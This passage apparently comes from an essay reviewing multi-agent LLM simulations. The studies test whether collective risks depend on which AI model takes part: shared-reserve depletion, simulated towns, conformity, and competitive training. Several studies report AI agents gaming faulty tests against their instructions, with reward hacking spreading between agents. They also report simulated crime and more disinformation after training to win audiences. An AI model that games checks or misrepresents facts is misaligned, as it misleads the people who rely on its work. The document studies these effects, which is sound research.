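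The two figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the technology, the users or their willingness to give feedback had changed. Users also rated conversations with this potential positively more often than average, which fits Oberman's assumption about approval but does not show that reliance caused the approval.

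The study supports the claim that using AI leads individuals to defer to it, at least for a small minority of users. Sharma and colleagues suggest how this could lead to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much, a growing share of important work may stop reflecting human values. However, their data do not show this happening in any company or ministry. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations but had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. A programmer can hand over most of a job to AI without deferring to it about anything personal, and the employer may still need fewer programmers.

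## Experiments that keep the structure and change the AI agents

Critch predicts outcomes that would come about whichever AI systems took part, and so do Kulveit and colleagues. The direct test is to keep the rules, incentives and network the same, replace the agents, and see whether the outcome changes. Nobody can do this with a national economy, but it is fairly easy with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because researchers can give the same instructions and tools to another company's model and run everything again. Gode and Sunder did something similar when they ran the same auction with people and with traders that made random bids and offers.

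Researchers need to replace agents with different models, because swapping one copy of a model for another shows only whether chance matters. Replacing one agent is a different experiment from replacing all of them, since a model may behave differently among different models than among copies of itself. Researchers also need to change the rules while keeping the same agents. If a group of models emptied a fishery under every set of rules, their shared tendencies would explain the outcome better than the rules would.

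Such comparisons go back to at least 2024, when Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had populations of three models play a donation game over several generations and found that cooperation depended heavily on the model. In GovSim, another 2024 simulation, agents shared resources such as a fishery. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource.

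### Three models drain one reserve

Some outcomes do stay the same when the model changes. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four households that generate some of their own electricity and share a reserve. In each run, four copies of one model made the households' decisions. The agents were told to keep their own power on for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce what was available later. They could not communicate and did not know that the run would last 24 rounds.

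The reserve refills itself much as a fish stock does. If it holds S kilowatt-hours (kWh) and has a capacity of K, each round it gains:

rS(1 − S/K)

Here r is the refill rate. The gain is largest, at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. With K at 60 and r at 0.611, a half-full reserve gains about 9.2 kWh a round. After using their own electricity, the households together still need 11 kWh a round. If they take all of it from the reserve, the reserve shrinks by 1.8 kWh in the first round. Once it is down to 15 kWh, it gains only 6.9 kWh a round and shrinks by 4.1 kWh. The households can prevent this by switching off appliances they don't urgently need.

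The main conditions differed only in r. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, as a fraction of the half-full level.

| Households' need, compared with the largest possible refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 120% | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| 120%, with more reasoning | 0.463 | 0.102 | 0.581 |

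All three models began to overuse the reserve at the same point, and at 120% they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Depletion was therefore agent-agnostic across these models at their usual low reasoning effort, but the size of the shortfall varied by model. At 110%, Grok's shortfall was nearly three times GPT's. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall by over three quarters but did not help the other two.

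Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested households would do. These households would keep the reserve going if they valued each round 5% less than the one before, but at 10% less they would drain it about as badly as the models did. So the rules and self-interest empty the reserve only if the agents also behave as if they were impatient, whether because they plan badly, misunderstand how the reserve refills or fail to coordinate. The claim that anyone who shares this reserve will empty it is therefore false if the possible replacements include patient households.

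### When users copy whatever pays

Differences between models may matter less if users can switch between them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. In one, each player can keep a unit of money or contribute it, and the group splits two units equally for each one contributed. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In both cases, everyone would be better off if everyone contributed.

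The researchers asked the models for some strategies that served the group and others that were selfish. When all the strategies in a group were selfish and came from the same model, Gemini's still contributed enough for the group to do well, while GPT's did almost as badly as possible. The outcome in this game therefore depended on the model.

They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of peers who earned more. Total payoffs were scored from 0% for the worst possible to 100% for the best. Groups of four ended between 57% and 91% in the three games. Groups of 64 ended between 4% and 23%, and selfish strategies dominated all three games. This is much like the pressure Critch describes, and it came from the size of the groups, which is a feature of the structure.

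But users could copy any of the three models. If they could have chosen only Gemini, the contribution game might have ended much better, because even Gemini's selfish strategies were fairly cooperative. The simulated users also had no brand loyalty and could switch freely. The result therefore supports a claim only about markets where selfish strategies are available and people readily adopt them, not about every large group of AI agents.

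### Five societies with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences. Their company, Emergence AI, built a simulated town where agents must obtain resources to stay alive. The agents can write, trade, vote on laws, steal and commit arson, although the rules forbid theft and violence. Five towns, differing only in their agents' models, each started with ten agents and ran for fifteen days.

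| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | Moderate |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | No votes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | Few proposals |
| All four models | 3 | Medium | Many votes, little agreement |

The Grok town died out within four days, after 183 crimes by Fortune's (2026) count. The GPT-5-mini town also died out, but with little crime and no votes. The two towns had the same outcome if we count only survivors, so an agent-agnostic claim has to specify both which agents it covers and in how much detail it describes the outcome.

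Models also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves, so averaging the results from the other four towns would not have predicted the mixed town's results. The figures come from one run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs went broadly the same way.

The households in the energy experiment chose only four quantities each round, while the townspeople had more than 120 tools. More options give models more room to differ, just as a ferry owner without competitors can run the company in many ways. This may explain why the towns diverged so much more, but the two experiments also used different models and measured different things.

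### How far cheating spreads

The largest of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), concerns a habit that spreads from agent to agent. It reports 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it plays. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

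In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. Of the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the other, with the same model and the same kinds of network, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

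All the agents in these networks ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that accounted for more than 80% of the agents in the whole study. The network results are good evidence about how cheating spreads among copies of this model, but they do not test what happens when another model replaces it. The evidence on that comes from smaller experiments in which agents saw a record of their teammates' work, with some cheats marked as accepted.

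| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat raised the rate by 41 to 77 percentage points in these three models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test. The contagion was therefore robust across OpenAI's models and also appeared in two open models, but it was not robust across all six commercial models. Five of those six came from OpenAI, so they cover a narrower range than one might expect from six models.

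Claude models do sometimes follow bad examples. In a different setting, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied a teammate's cheating up to 85% of the time, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

The structure also mattered, at least for models that could be led to cheat. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying by gpt-5.6-luna from 96% to 68%. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings from the honest agents and 30% without them.

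A network that mixes susceptible agents with agents that never cheat might behave differently again. Suppose each agent that cheats would lead two neighbours to cheat if everyone were susceptible. If 60% of agents never cheat, each cheating agent leads only 0.8 others to cheat on average, and the outbreak dies out. Replacing most of the susceptible agents with ones that never cheat would therefore end the outbreak, even though replacing any one of them would hardly matter.

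### One rule of conformity, different results

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer a way to work out which replacements matter. In their simulations, each agent held one of two opinions. One agent at a time saw how many others held each opinion and then chose again. If m is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance of choosing the first is:

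P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures how much the model favours the first opinion. The formula fitted nearly all combinations of nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions.

If β is large and h is small, a group can get stuck on an opinion that it would have rejected if it had started evenly split. In an invented example, two models both slightly favour the first opinion (h = 0.2), and a large group of each starts with everyone holding the second. Once the groups settle, about 94% still hold the second opinion in the group with β = 2, while about 97% have moved to the first in the group with β = 1.5. In the real data, groups could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

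This is a good microfoundation for an agent-agnostic claim because it also shows the claim's limits. Replacing one model with another leaves the result unchanged if the new model's β and h keep the group on the same side of the boundary. De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned" only in the sense that it went against its own usual preference, which need not be harmful.

### Training models to win

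Different agents could also become alike because the same rewards change them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote competing versions of a message. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers then chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. The table shows the share of messages with each problem and gives a range where the two methods differed.

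| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5–25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |
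| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7–1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2–1.4% |

Behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by 15–29%, while disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 139–189%. Even after training, Llama produced more disinformation than Qwen, so the choice of model mattered more than the competition for this problem.

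The study's best-known figures obscure such differences because they come from two different models. El and Zou's summary pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The training that produced that rise increased Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 percentage points.

It is also unclear how much deception helped the models win. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40–57%, yet its win rate against the untrained model improved by about half a point at most. Llama's win rate improved more, and real people preferred its trained pitches to the originals 56% of the time. But El and Zou did not test whether the deceptive pitches were the ones that won. Critch's competitive pressure also requires honest sellers to go out of business, and none did in this experiment.

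### Growing a risk from local rules

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes several of the researchers behind the energy experiment, proposes a general method for such work. Researchers would reproduce each collective risk in a simulation from explicit local rules, such as who sees whose output, who acts first and what agents remember. They would then vary these rules one at a time, test remedies in the same simulation, and compare the results with deployed systems. The requirement to reproduce the risk comes from the modeller Joshua Epstein, who held that nobody has explained how a social pattern emerges until they have produced it in a simulation.

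In one experiment, agents repeatedly browsed 48 news items in random order and chose which to endorse. Some agents could see how many likes each item had. They chose almost entirely from the first few positions and did not choose items near the bottom, however popular. Likes mattered only among the top items, where having at least one helped but having more did not. Whoever controls the order of the feed could therefore steer the group.

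The proposal explicitly adopts a form of methodological individualism and cites Weber and Coleman. Like analytical sociology, it follows the steps of Coleman's diagram. Its standard is weaker than Watkins's because it doesn't require deduction, but stricter than Little's in 2012 because a plausible story about the individuals must also work when run as a simulation. Weber would probably have found the news-feed simulation incomplete, since it explains why attention converged but not why a model favours the item at the top.

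Growing a pattern shows that certain rules are sufficient to produce it when certain agents follow them. Other agents might not produce it, so researchers would still have to repeat the simulation with different models. Pierucci and colleagues also suggest that a feature is less likely to be part of the mechanism if the pattern survives a change to it. This is sensible for most processes but can mislead for robust ones, where a backup may take over, like the rulers in Elster's example of preemption. To find such a backup, researchers would have to disable both it and the usual cause at once.

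### Short runs, similar models and no regulators

These experiments are short compared with the processes in the AI risk stories. The energy runs lasted 24 rounds and the towns ran for 15 days, while selection among firms or investors can take decades. Several of the studies also used small, cheap models, and Gemini's improvement with more reasoning suggests that more capable models might behave differently.

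Shared training is a harder problem, because companies train their models on much of the same text and then train them to be helpful assistants. If three models all drain a reserve, the cause may be their similar training rather than the rules they face. Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement. Claude's refusal to cheat refutes the claim that any model would copy an accepted cheat, but agreement among similar models supports a claim only about models like them.

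Most of the simulations also lack institutions that could respond. One exception is *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), in which five agents who share a fishery can write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down. Being able to govern themselves was therefore not enough to save the group, though all the voters were AI agents.

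None of the experiments includes a human regulator, owner or customer who might intervene. In the energy runs where need was 120% of the largest refill, the reserve was less than half full by about the seventh round, and on average it ran out between the fourteenth and the twentieth. A regulator who checked the reserve would have had several rounds to impose a quota.
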